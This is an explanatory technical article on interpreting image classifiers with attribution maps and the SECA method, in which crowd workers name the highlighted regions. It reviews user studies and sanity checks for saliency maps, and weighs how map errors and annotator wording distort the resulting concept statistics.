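# Interpreting image classifiers by having people label the pixels that attribution maps highlight

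## What a heatmap leaves unanswered, and the method in outline

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it. It receives the picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel of a colour image, and computes a score for each class it can assign, such as "ambulance" or "moving van". It predicts the class with the highest score or, if it can give one picture several labels, every class that scores above a set threshold. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Because nobody writes their rules, people can't simply read them to learn whether a network that labels ambulances almost perfectly relies on the flashing lights or on the kind of street where people photograph ambulances. Interpretability research tries to find out. In one group of methods, people name what is visible in the parts of a picture that mattered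 to the classifier's prediction, and statistics over these names show what the classifier tends to use.

These methods begin picking out the parts that mattered with an attribution map, which scores each pixel of one image by how much it influenced the classifier's output. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022), a review, illustrates the scale with a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which holds more than 150,000 input values. An attribution method computes a contribution for each value, often from how much the class score would change if the value changed slightly. Software then usually draws the scores over the picture as a heatmap. Many authors call an attribution map a "saliency map".

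An attribution map is a local explanation, meaning that it explains one prediction on one image. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from a global explanation, which covers a whole class, a set of examples or the entire model. People who have to decide whether to trust a classifier mostly want a global explanation, which an attribution map doesn't provide.

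### Cross, flash light or blue sky

*What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) uses the ambulance as its running example. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a classifier that tells ambulances from vans relies on the red cross and the flash lights, or on something in the background such as blue sky. This is a validation question because the auditor is testing a hypothesis. A developer with no particular suspicion would instead ask an exploration question: which concepts in the images does the model rely on? The answer might be that the model associates a cross sign together with a flash light with "ambulance", and a black wheel together with a white car with "van".

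The answers in both cases consist of semantic concepts, visible things that a person can name, and often involve several at once. A model might require the cross and the light together, or classify a vehicle as a van because it has no stripe. A method that can only test one concept at a time would miss both patterns.

Suppose the auditor has only attribution maps. On one ambulance, the map highlights a patch on the side panel that contains a cross, the colour red, a sharp edge between red and white, and some of the panel itself. The map shows where the classifier found something useful, but not which of these features it used. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) illustrates the same problem with birds. The heatmaps tend to highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, and they look almost identical, although the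 classifier may depend on a colour in one case and on a beak shape in another.

Some heatmaps are easy to interpret. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) points out that if a classifier recognises horses by a copyright watermark that often appears in horse pictures, a heatmap highlighting the watermark makes the fault obvious. But the viewer still has to identify the highlighted region as a watermark, and the case is easy only because the region contains a single thing that is clearly irrelevant to recognising a horse.

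The auditor also has to read many maps. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two cat photographs, with the ears brighter in one map than in the other. The auditor can't tell from either map, or from both together, how important ears are to the prediction "cat". An auditor comparing ambulances with vans would have to go through the images one by one, name each bright region, remember that the "siren" in the third image is the same thing as the "flash light" in the ninetieth, and compare the tallies for the two classes.

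People do poorly at a much simpler version of this job. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, some with the class name written in the picture as a caption, and used caption-free pictures to check whether each network relied on the object or the caption. They then showed 50 online workers sets of four images with their attribution maps and asked them to rate how much the object and the caption mattered to the network. The workers' ratings were right 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. More worryingly, workers who were wrong felt very confident about as often as workers who were right.

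### The 2020 user study

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people who have seen some of a network's attribution maps are better at predicting what it will do next, as they should be if the maps help them understand it. The 64 participants had a technical background, and the network detected 20 kinds of object in photographs. Each participant predicted whether the network would detect a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others, and earned an extra 50 pence for every correct prediction.

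Each photograph came with 12 similar pictures from the training data and the network's prediction for each. The network had correctly found the animal in six of them, missed it in three, and reported it in three where it was absent. Half the participants also saw an attribution map for each example, but never for the photograph they had to judge. Independently of whether they saw the maps, half saw the network's numerical scores, which made no significant difference.

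Participants who saw maps correctly predicted the network's answer 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for participants who did not. The difference just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.045). Participants with maps were no more confident in their predictions. Across all groups, people did well on photographs in which the network correctly found the animal (79.4% correct) and badly on its false alarms (46.9%) and misses (36.7%). They expected the network to be right about two times in three, but it was right on six of the 14 photographs.

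In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give different figures, 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses, without explaining the difference; these may describe only the people who saw maps. They also warn that their design does not support conclusions about the separate types of outcome, because they did not fully vary the order of the tasks and included no photograph in which the network correctly reported that the animal was absent. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%, compared with 60.7% for the group with maps. Participants could not have known this, but 60.7% still seems too low to show a working understanding of the network.

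Participants also listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9% of the features they listed were ones a map can highlight, such as legs, tail or outline, compared with 54.6% without maps. Those without maps more often mentioned the background or the colour of the horse pictures. So the maps helped people notice features such as the legs, but people could not do much with that information. A map doesn't measure how far the score for "horse" would fall if the legs were out of view. It also can't mark contrast or lighting, which don't belong to particular pixels, and it shows very little when the network misses an animal. Alqaraawi and colleagues concluded that explanations of single images need to be accompanied by a global explanation that measures how strongly a feature such as a nose influences a prediction such as "cat".

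Their study used one network, one attribution method and two animals, with photographs chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard. In a larger, later study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) had 1,150 online participants learn from examples how a classifier behaves, then predict its output on new images without seeing any explanation. Maps helped when the classifier used the background to distinguish wolves from huskies. In the last session, people who had trained with the best of six attribution methods predicted 84.1% of outputs correctly, against 62.9% for people who had trained without maps. None of the six methods helped when the classifier confused kit foxes with red foxes.

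Colin and colleagues attribute the failure to the maps not showing what the model sees in the highlighted regions. They found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, and the fox regions looked very much alike. This correlation covers only three sets of pictures, so it isn't enough to establish the explanation, but the explanation is plausible. Anyone can recognise snow in a highlighted background, but it is hard to see how two patches of fox differ until someone describes the difference.

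Attribution maps help with some tasks. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared maps with no explanation. Of those 47, 55.3% found some benefit, 70.2% some null effect and 29.8% some harm (one study can report several outcomes). But the maps don't contain enough information to answer the ambulance question, which concerns a whole class and has to be answered in words.

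### Two ways to bring in concepts

By 2021 researchers already had two well-known methods that worked with concepts over a whole class. Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), suits validation. The user collects images that show a concept, say stripes, along with random images that serve as a contrast. The method feeds both sets through the network, records the activations (the numbers that the network computes at some inner layer), and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept's vector *v*. For each zebra image *x* the method then computes

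S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where *f(x)* is the layer's activations and *h* the "zebra" score as a function of them. S(x) is positive if a small push of the activations towards "striped" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive, so a score of 0.9 would mean that the push helps in nine zebra pictures out of ten. Since any random heap of images also yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

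This approach requires example images of each concept. Balayn and colleagues estimate 50 to 150 per concept, but Kim and colleagues used only 30 in one of their tests, so the number may matter less than the kind of image. To test "cross sign but no blue sky", the user must find pictures that show exactly that combination. The user must also think of the concept first, which makes exploration laborious.

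ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, removes that last burden. It takes images of one class, 50 in their experiments, and cuts each into segments at three sizes to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It then passes every segment through a network, groups segments with similar activations, discards outliers, and computes a TCAV score for each group. For the class "basketball", the most important group in a widely used network showed the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked.

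But the researchers supplied the word "jerseys". ACE itself returns a group of image patches, and a person has to decide what they have in common. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe such groups in one word, and on average 56% chose the most frequent word or a synonym of it. They took this as a sign of consistent meaning, which is reasonable for free answers, but nearly half the participants chose some other word. Balayn and colleagues found more ambiguous groups, such as one with patches of grey water, a grey shark fin and a grey shark belly, where the concept could be the colour or the shark. They also found, with support from controlled tests, that ACE tends to miss concepts made up of several others.

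### SECA in outline

The alternative that Balayn and colleagues propose is SECA (SEmantic Concept extraction and Analysis), which keeps the attribution maps and has people do the naming before any statistics begin. They set five requirements for it:

- Intelligibility: users can understand the output, which is why it consists of ordinary nouns and adjectives.
- Effortlessness: users do as little mental work as possible, and in particular do not have to compare images themselves.
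- Utility: the method answers both validation and exploration questions.
- Fidelity: the output describes the model's behaviour correctly and comprehensively. SECA therefore collects names only for highlighted regions, and it inherits any errors in the highlighting.
- Scalability: the method copes with many images at a reasonable cost, which led the researchers to paid online workers and to a random sample of the images.

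The procedure itself has five steps.

1. Map: an attribution method computes a map for each sampled image and the label that the classifier gave it.
2. Annotate: people draw boxes around the things they recognise in the highlighted areas and describe each with a noun and adjectives, for instance "cross" and "blue".
3. Reconcile: software corrects the spelling and merges different annotators' words for the same thing into one label.
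4. Tabulate: the labels go into a concept table, with one row per image, one column per concept, and a 1 wherever an annotator named the concept in a highlighted region of that image.
5. Query: statistical tests on the table show which concepts, alone or in combinations such as "cross AND flash light", go with which predicted label, and how strongly.

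## Attribution maps and their errors

SECA's annotators label only the regions that the attribution map highlights, so they miss any cue the map fails to highlight and label objects it highlights by mistake.

### Three ways to compute a map

The simplest map uses the plain input gradient. Write x for the image and y(x) for the network's score for the class in question. If a network merely multiplied each input value by a fixed weight and added up the results, the size of each weight would show how much that value mattered. Real networks are more complicated, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that a linear function approximates the network in the immediate neighbourhood of any one image. The weights of that function are the derivatives

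G(x) = ∂y(x)/∂x.

A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value, so the map's score for the pixel in row i and column j is

M(i, j) = max( |G_red(i, j)|, |G_green(i, j)|, |G_blue(i, j)| ).

One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives a map of the same size. Taking absolute values discards the sign of each gradient. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that this gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs, perhaps because the sign depends on the surroundings. For example, a ball has a negative gradient if it is dark on a bright background and a positive one if it is white on a dark background.

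A plain gradient map looks like a cloud of bright specks, denser on the object than elsewhere, with many specks in places that nobody would pick out. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives simply fluctuate from one image to the next. To check, they changed a photograph gradually into a version that looks identical to a person, and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, yet the derivatives swung widely. An average over the neighbourhood should therefore mean more than the value at one exact image. SmoothGrad estimates this average by adding random noise to the image n times:

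M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ G(x + ε_s), for s = 1 to n,

where each ε_s is noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Contributions that change sign from copy to copy cancel, and those that persist remain. The map is as fine as the plain gradient's but visibly cleaner. Smilkov and colleagues allow for the awkward possibility that some of the scattered pixels really do matter to the network, in which case smoothing would remove part of the truth.

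Balayn and colleagues chose SmoothGrad because it responds to the network's parameters and reduces noise, although SECA would work with any attribution method. After some trials, they set the noise level σ to 5 and the number of noisy copies n to 10. Smilkov and colleagues had recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses 5% to 20% with about 50 copies. Balayn and colleagues give no unit for σ, which could mean 5 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, about 2% of the range, or 5%. Either way, the noise was weaker than Smilkov and colleagues recommended. Averaging 10 copies instead of 50 also makes the sampling error about 2.2 times (√5) as large. SECA's maps were probably more speckled than SmoothGrad maps need to be.

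Grad-CAM works inside the network. A convolutional network passes the image through layers of small filters, and the outputs of each filter form a channel, a grid that records where in the picture the filter responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last such layer, whose filters tend to respond to things like object parts and whose grid still preserves rough positions. Let A^k be the grid of channel k, with Z cells. The method first computes one weight per channel, the average gradient over the grid,

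α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A^k_ij,

and then adds up the weighted channels,

L = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A^k ),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. (When the aim is to label a channel rather than explain a prediction, its own activation map can take the place of the attribution map.) In VGG-16, a widely used network, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, each corresponding to 16 by 16 pixels of the input. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, which produces soft blobs.

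Grad-CAM's coarse maps separate classes well. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "cat" covers only the cat, while guided backpropagation gives almost the same map for both animals. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network. But a Grad-CAM blob over the cat doesn't show whether the cat's stripes or its ears mattered. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes the same trade-off between fine, noisy gradient maps and coarse maps that carry more information about the class.

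The averaging in the formula for α_k can also make Grad-CAM highlight regions that had no influence on the network's output. Suppose a channel responds to red crosses, but the later layers use only crosses near the middle of the picture. The channel gets one positive weight for the whole grid, so Grad-CAM also highlights a cross in the corner, which the later layers ignored.

### From scores to a region with a name

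People can't directly label an attribution map made of 50,176 scores, so software usually keeps only the pixels that score above a threshold and treats each connected patch as a region. Selvaraju and colleagues kept pixels scoring above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest patch. Simonyan and colleagues used the top 5% of pixels to sample the object's colours and the bottom 30% to sample the background's. A segmentation program then extended the object across similar colours, because the map may cover only the object's most distinctive part.

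The top 5% of a 224 by 224 map is always about 2,500 pixels, whether the network relied on a tiny watermark or on the whole scene. A threshold set at a fraction of the maximum score lets the area vary, but a single extreme pixel can raise the maximum and shrink the region to almost nothing. Gradient maps do contain a few such pixels, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the scores at the 99th percentile before display. Keeping only the largest patch makes sense for finding one object, but an auditor who wants to know about both the cross and the flash light would miss one of them, because they are in different places.

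The threshold also affects which concepts the annotators find. In a picture of an ambulance, for example, a map might score the flashing light 1.0, the cross 0.6, the stripe 0.3 and the sky 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 leaves the light and the cross, and a threshold of 0.2 adds the stripe. Since the concept table holds only ones and zeros, the stripe then counts as much as the light, although its score is less than a third of the light's. If this happens in most ambulance pictures, the choice of threshold decides whether "stripe" appears among the answers. Balayn and colleagues report no threshold, so each annotator presumably chose a cut-off by eye. Some later systems avoid the choice by averaging the scores inside ready-made segments of the picture.

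SECA's table depends on the particular network only through the predicted labels and the attribution maps, so the maps must depend on what the network has learned. Having people name everything in each photograph instead would cost more, as Balayn and colleagues note, and would bring in concepts that have nothing to do with the model. The second problem is more serious. Suppose buildings stand behind 70% of ambulances and 30% of vans. A table of everything visible would then strongly link "building" to "ambulance" even if the classifier ignores buildings, and any other classifier with the same predictions would get the same table.

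### Tests of fidelity

Some attribution maps don't reflect what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of a trained Inception v3 network with random ones, block by block, from the output down to the input, in 17 stages. After each stage they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same however many blocks were randomized, as did maps that combined guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

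Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the pixel values. The correlation between old and new maps fell to zero almost at once when the comparison included plus and minus signs. With the signs removed, it stayed high, and the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible after several stages. An annotator shown such a map would have labelled the parts of a bird, even though the network could no longer recognize birds.

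In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them until the networks had memorised more than 95%. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. SECA's choice of SmoothGrad is therefore fairly well supported, though passing the test shows only that a map responds to the network's training, not that the map is correct.

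The test pictures may also have contributed to the failures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to predict the digit and another to predict the shape. On these images, even guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. When a photograph has a single object in the middle, almost any map will highlight that object, so a good map is hard to distinguish from an uninformative one. This result weakens the case against particular methods, but someone auditing how a classifier recognizes ambulances works with photographs much like those in the original test.

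Other researchers tried to measure fidelity directly. A typical metric deletes the highest-scoring pixels and records how far the class score falls, and the result can depend on what replaces them. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found little consistency in how researchers calculate such metrics, and showed that the differences affect the measured fidelity. They also applied reliability measures from psychological testing and concluded that rankings of attribution methods can be untrustworthy. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, tested several methods and metrics and similarly concluded that existing evaluations rest on implicit assumptions and don't allow a fair comparison. They also argue that the maps contain too little information to explain a network's accuracy,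 the relationship between its classes or the effect of modifying an image. SECA looks for the relationship between classes in its table rather than in any single map, so this objection is less serious for it than the lack of a trustworthy metric, without which nobody can tell how much of the table to believe.

Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, compared a method of their own with 12 others that hide parts of an image and record how the network's score changes. As controls, they included a map of random numbers and a blurred blob in the centre of the picture, neither of which uses the network. One test set, VisA, had 100 photographs of defective industrial products with the defect outlined. They measured the chance that a random pixel inside the defect outscores a random pixel outside it, which is 0.5 for guesswork. The central blob reached 0.688. LIME,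 one of the best-known attribution methods, reached 0.656, and two others also scored below the blob. The margins of error overlap, so these methods may not be worse than the blob, but they did no better. On crops from lymph-node slides that contain a tumour, the blob scored 0.681 and most of the established methods fell below it.

The same experiment shows how much a method's rating depends on the metric. RISE, which averages the effects of many random masks, scored a high 0.923 on VisA. But only 2.1% of the total score on its maps fell inside the defect, against 1.9% for the random map and 38% for another method, PartitionSHAP. RISE ranks the right pixels near the top but spreads its scores almost evenly over the picture. Keeping the top few per cent of pixels on such a map would often find the defect, while keeping every pixel above 15% of the maximum would probably return most of the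 photograph. If people will then name the highlighted regions, the map and its threshold need testing together.

These figures are limited evidence about SECA. All 12 methods hide parts of the image, whereas SmoothGrad, which SECA uses, relies on gradients. The outlines mark where the defect is, but a network may detect defective products by some other sign. Still, the blob is an easy control to add, and annotators learn little about where to look from an attribution method that can't beat it.

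### How a faulty map becomes a wrong answer

When an attribution map highlights scattered pixels, the annotator has to decide what they belong to. Thirty specks across an ambulance's side panel, the road and a tree might be labeled "panel", all three objects or nothing. People tend to choose the label that fits what they expect a classifier to use, a form of confirmation bias that Adebayo and colleagues warn about. The concept table would then partly reflect the annotators' assumptions about ambulances.

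Edges distort attribution maps in a more regular way. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a very small network that applies one 3-by-3-pixel filter, sets negative results to zero and sums the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding filter outputs are positive. Inside a patch of uniform colour, the same outputs are positive around every pixel, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, different outputs are positive and the gradient changes, even if the filter's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deep networks.

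If so, annotators will name things with strong outlines. Wheels and windows appear on both vans and ambulances, so they would mostly cancel out when the two classes are compared. Lettering and stripes appear mainly on ambulances, so they would be associated with that label even if the network ignored them. An auditor who suspects that the classifier relies on blue sky may wrongly conclude that it doesn't, because the sky is too smooth to be highlighted. Maps do sometimes highlight smooth backgrounds, though. SECA's annotators found highlighted water in photographs of sharks.

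Objects next to a cue get into the table because the regions are larger than the cues. A Grad-CAM cell covers 256 pixels before any enlargement, and SECA's annotators draw rectangles, which include whatever is in the corners. In a test where this happened, Balayn and colleagues wrote dates, times and city names into photographs of pedestrians so that the network could tell the "female" and "male" labels apart by the text. The concept "coat" was also significantly associated with the label. Annotators had named it in 13% of the female images and 2% of the male ones, always next to the text. Its typicality score (Cramér's V, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one) was 0.19, compared with about 0.5 for the strongest real cue. Balayn and colleagues suspect noise in the maps, though they say the network may occasionally have used coats.

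Missed cues are harder to notice, because an empty column in the table looks the same whether the network ignored the concept or the map failed to show it. Some gaps are harmless. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani, 2025) describes maps that highlight an aeroplane's wings but not its body. Such a map is flawed for someone who wants the aeroplane's outline, but correct for an auditor if the network relies on the wings. Selvaraju and colleagues' results show how often the highlighted region differs from the object. When they drew a box around the region highlighted for VGG-16, the box did not match the object's location in more than a third of the images that the network had classified correctly.

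Other gaps hide cues that the network does use. If the "ambulance" score rises with the evidence for a flash light and then levels off, a tiny change to a large, clear light barely affects the score. The gradient there is close to zero, even though the light decided the classification. Methods that hide parts of the image have a similar weakness. If there are two lights on the roof, covering either one may leave the score unchanged, and Danese and colleagues acknowledge that their own search can miss such redundant evidence. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel value miss black objects if the software encodes black as zero, so they would miss the wheels if a classifier recognised vans by their black wheels.

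When a shortcut appears in few images, the maps' failures to show it matter more. According to *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), the watermark that models could use to identify horses in a well-known dataset appeared in only about 20% of the horse training images, and maps may not reveal a shortcut every time a model uses it. If the maps showed the watermark in half of the images that contained it, 100 horse pictures would produce about ten entries in the table.

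Some cues don't occupy a separate region of the image. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a golf ball, whose round shape and dimples share the same pixels. A colour cast covers every pixel. Suppose all the ambulance photographs have a warm tint, and the network's score depends on the average redness of the image. Each of the 50,176 pixels then has the same small gradient, so the map is flat. A rule that keeps the top 5% of pixels still returns a region, but other, weaker influences on the score determine which one. The annotator then names whatever is there, and the table records a window or a stripe instead of the tint. SECA's adjectives help somewhat, because an annotator may write "yellow" beside a panel that ought to be white, but only if the tint is strong enough to notice. Blur, camera noise and overall brightness have no obvious adjective.

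### Why more images help with some errors only

Balayn and colleagues argue that annotation errors should not propagate, because SECA keeps only concepts with a statistically significant link to the label. The argument also applies to errors in the maps, and it largely holds when those errors are random. If stray specks lead people to name "sky" in 10% of ambulance images and 10% of van images, the expected difference between the classes is zero, and the observed difference tends towards zero as the number of images grows.

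Even random errors shrink the measured difference between classes. Suppose the maps should highlight a flash light in 80% of ambulance images and 10% of van images, but miss it 30% of the time in both classes. The shares fall to 56% and 7%, and the difference falls from 70 percentage points to 49. Using more images makes the estimate of 49 more precise but doesn't bring it back to 70. A weak cue may then fall below the cut-off, though strong ones will still pass it.

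When an error is correlated with the class label, collecting more data makes the false concept look more certain. "Coat" probably became significant because the highlighting spilled from the text onto the clothes, and more of the women than of the men in the photographs wore something that annotators called a coat. This could happen even if the highlighting spilled equally often in both classes. If 13% and 2% are the true rates at which the procedure produces the word, the gap of 11 points is about two standard errors wide with 50 images per class, which is barely significant. It is nearly four standard errors wide with 150 images per class and nearly twelve with 1,500.

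Balayn and colleagues found that SECA's scores stabilize quickly. Compared with a reference set of 400 annotated images, the average error in Cramér's V fell from 0.2 with 20 images to 0.026 with 300. But the reference images went through the same attribution method, so any systematic fault in that method would affect both sets, and the shrinking error can't show whether the scores are correct.

An auditor could adapt the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues by keeping the trained network's predicted labels, computing maps from a copy with random weights, and having people annotate those maps as well. Any concept that is still associated with "ambulance" must come from the photographs, the attribution method or the annotators, since the copy has learned nothing. This check requires a second round of annotation.

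## How people name the highlighted regions

SECA has paid online workers name the highlighted regions, so its answers also depend on what the workers notice and which words they choose.

### SECA's annotation task

Each worker sees a photograph with its attribution map and goes through the highlighted areas one by one. In each area, the worker draws a rectangle around something recognisable, types one word for its entity type, and then adds attributes such as colour, texture or length.

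Workers label a highlighted patch over a pedestrian's short black hair with the type "hair" and the attributes "black" and "short". Balayn and colleagues had workers draw rectangles because they are faster to draw than outlines. They gave workers no list of words to choose from and asked them to be specific, because software can later merge "claw" and "antenna" into "lobster" but can't split "lobster" into its parts.

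Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, named the highlighted regions. Each task consisted of ten images with their maps, and three workers did each task. The workers came from the UK and the USA, and each had at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 85%. In a pilot study, some workers used much more precise words than others, so the final instructions encouraged everyone to look up specialist terms.

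Automatic checks required at least one box per image, and at least one type and one attribute per box. The researchers also discarded the words of anyone who spent less than a set time on each image, though they don't give the limit. These filters catch empty and hasty work, but a worker who draws one labeled box per image and then waits would pass both. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* describes the general difficulty with such jobs. Workers have to find every instance and label each one, so those who search more thoroughly have more to label, for no extra money if the pay per task is fixed.

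In SECA, most workers who finished in under 15 minutes gave one or two annotations of simple areas per image. Those who took longer averaged 2.8 annotations per image, and the most thorough submission had 66 for its ten images. Few workers covered all the highlighted areas, but Balayn and colleagues report that combining several workers' annotations gave enough coverage.

A task took 28 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 11. On a scale from 1 (easy) to 5 (difficult), workers rated finding the highlighted areas and choosing attributes at 3.3, and drawing boxes and choosing entity types at 3.1. No single step stands out as the hard one. The labour for 300 images, the number that Balayn and colleagues consider sufficient, is

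30 tasks × 3 workers × 28 minutes = 2,520 minutes = 42 hours,

or 8.4 minutes per image. They don't state what they paid. At 10 dollars an hour, the work would cost 420 dollars, before the platform's fee and the cost of replacing discarded work. That is cheap for auditing one important classifier. But the labels belong to one network's maps, so comparing two classifiers on the same photographs takes about 84 hours, and so does adding the control described earlier, in which people also annotate maps from a network with random weights.

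### Crowd workers against trained annotators

Balayn and colleagues tested whether online workers annotate well enough by comparing them with trained annotators, in this case the researchers themselves. They used a classifier that they had trained further on only three classes, lobsters, great white sharks and tench (a freshwater fish), expecting it to learn the typical backgrounds. They ran SECA once with their own annotations and once with the workers', and compared the two lists of significant concepts. The workers' list contained the main backgrounds the researchers expected: water for sharks; grass, trees and human body parts for tench; and plates for lobsters.

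The numerical agreement was much worse. In the table below, precision is the share of the crowd's concepts that match one on the researchers' list, and recall is the share of the researchers' concepts that the crowd also found. The error is the average difference in typicality score. The researchers repeated the comparison after merging their own words into broader ones. At the finest level they distinguished rice from tomato, at the medium level they called both "food", and at the coarsest level they called everything behind the animal "background".

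| Detail of the researchers' words | Precision | Recall | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Coarsest | 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

For comparison, the researchers annotated every image themselves when they tested how many images SECA needs. With 300 images, precision was about 0.9 and the error was 0.026. Changing the annotators therefore altered the results far more than changing the images did.

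Balayn and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in vocabulary. Their software compared the two lists using word embeddings, which are sequences of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. It counted two words as a match if their similarity was above a fixed threshold, and it missed some pairs that a person might accept. For example, the researchers wrote "shellfish" and "sauce", while the workers wrote "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid". Workers also divided the researchers' "human head" into "boy head", "man head" and "woman head".

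Differences in wording alone can produce errors of this size. Suppose the maps highlight a head in 60 of 100 tench pictures and in none of 100 lobster pictures. If every worker writes "head", Cramér's V is 0.65. If the workers divide the 60 heads equally among three words, V is 0.33 for each word. Differences in wording also explain why the error was largest at the coarsest level. The researchers had merged their own words but not the crowd's, so they were comparing one term for the whole lobster with the crowd's separate words for its parts.

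The precision figures are harder to interpret. At the coarsest level, the crowd found everything on the researchers' list, which is not surprising because the list had only a few words, such as "lobster" and "background". But 43% of the crowd's concepts had no match on the list. Some of these must be correct but too specific for the list, such as "plate", while others may be mistakes, and the figures don't distinguish between the two. Balayn and colleagues say that most of the apparently missing concepts were present under other names, but they give examples rather than a count, and it is easy to be too generous when deciding afterwards that "soup" means "sauce". They also don't report how the results change with the matching threshold.

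Comparing the boxes would be a better way to test whether two labels match. If the boxes for a worker's "oyster" and a researcher's "shellfish" overlap in the same photograph, the two people probably meant the same thing, regardless of how the software compares the words. *Datasets for the evaluation of explainability methods for computer vision models* (2023) has made SECA's annotated image sets public, though it is unclear from its description whether they include the crowd's labels.

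The researchers' list may also contain errors. They knew which backgrounds to expect and had agreed beforehand on how detailed their words should be. They didn't measure how well two trained annotators working separately agree, so nobody knows what precision a second expert would have reached.

Even if wording explains the whole gap, it still affects the audit, because an auditor who hires a crowd has to work with the crowd's labels. SECA merges similar labels afterwards, but in this test it left the heads in two groups, one of which looked irrelevant, so the auditor would have underestimated a real cue. The crowd also left out a few things, such as corn and lemon, probably because they were small and behind the main object. These omissions hardly matter for lobsters, but a crowd could miss a watermark for the same reason, since watermarks are often small and in the background too.

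Workers sometimes used more specific terms than the researchers. They distinguished caudal, dorsal and pectoral fins where the researchers had only written "fin", and some named the species of fish, including tench, carp and muskellunge. Balayn and colleagues count this as the main advantage of a crowd, since different people notice different things and know different words. The fin labels support this claim. The species names are less convincing, because a muskellunge is a kind of pike, and the only freshwater fish among the three classes was the tench. Encouraging people to look up precise terms probably leads them to choose some that are wrong.

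### Hiding the rest of the picture

SECA's workers see the whole photograph, so they know they are looking at an ambulance before they name the patch on its side. Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, argue that this knowledge draws people's attention away from the highlighted area. If a map highlights grass on a soccer field, a person who sees the whole picture may write "soccer field" when "grass" would describe the area better. An auditor reading "soccer field" would think the network recognises a place, when it may only respond to a green texture. Bianchi and colleagues therefore show people only the highlighted part.

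They also divide the map before anyone labels it. Grad-CAM adds a layer's channel grids A^k, each multiplied by its weight α_k, into one map. Bianchi and colleagues instead discard the channels with low or negative weights and group the rest by the part of the picture they respond to. They aim for roughly three to eight groups per layer, and a measure of how well the groups separate decides the exact number. Each group C gets a weight and a "cluster map",

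w_C = Σ α_k and A_C = (1/w_C) · Σ α_k A^k, for all k in C.

Adding up w_C · A_C over all the groups gives the Grad-CAM map of the kept channels, so the grouping loses only what the discarded channels contributed. Grad-CAM might highlight a church as a single blob, which the grouping can split into separate maps for the steeple and the roof, each with its own weight. But the groups depend on location, so channels that respond to a cat's whiskers and to the fur around them probably still end up in the same map.

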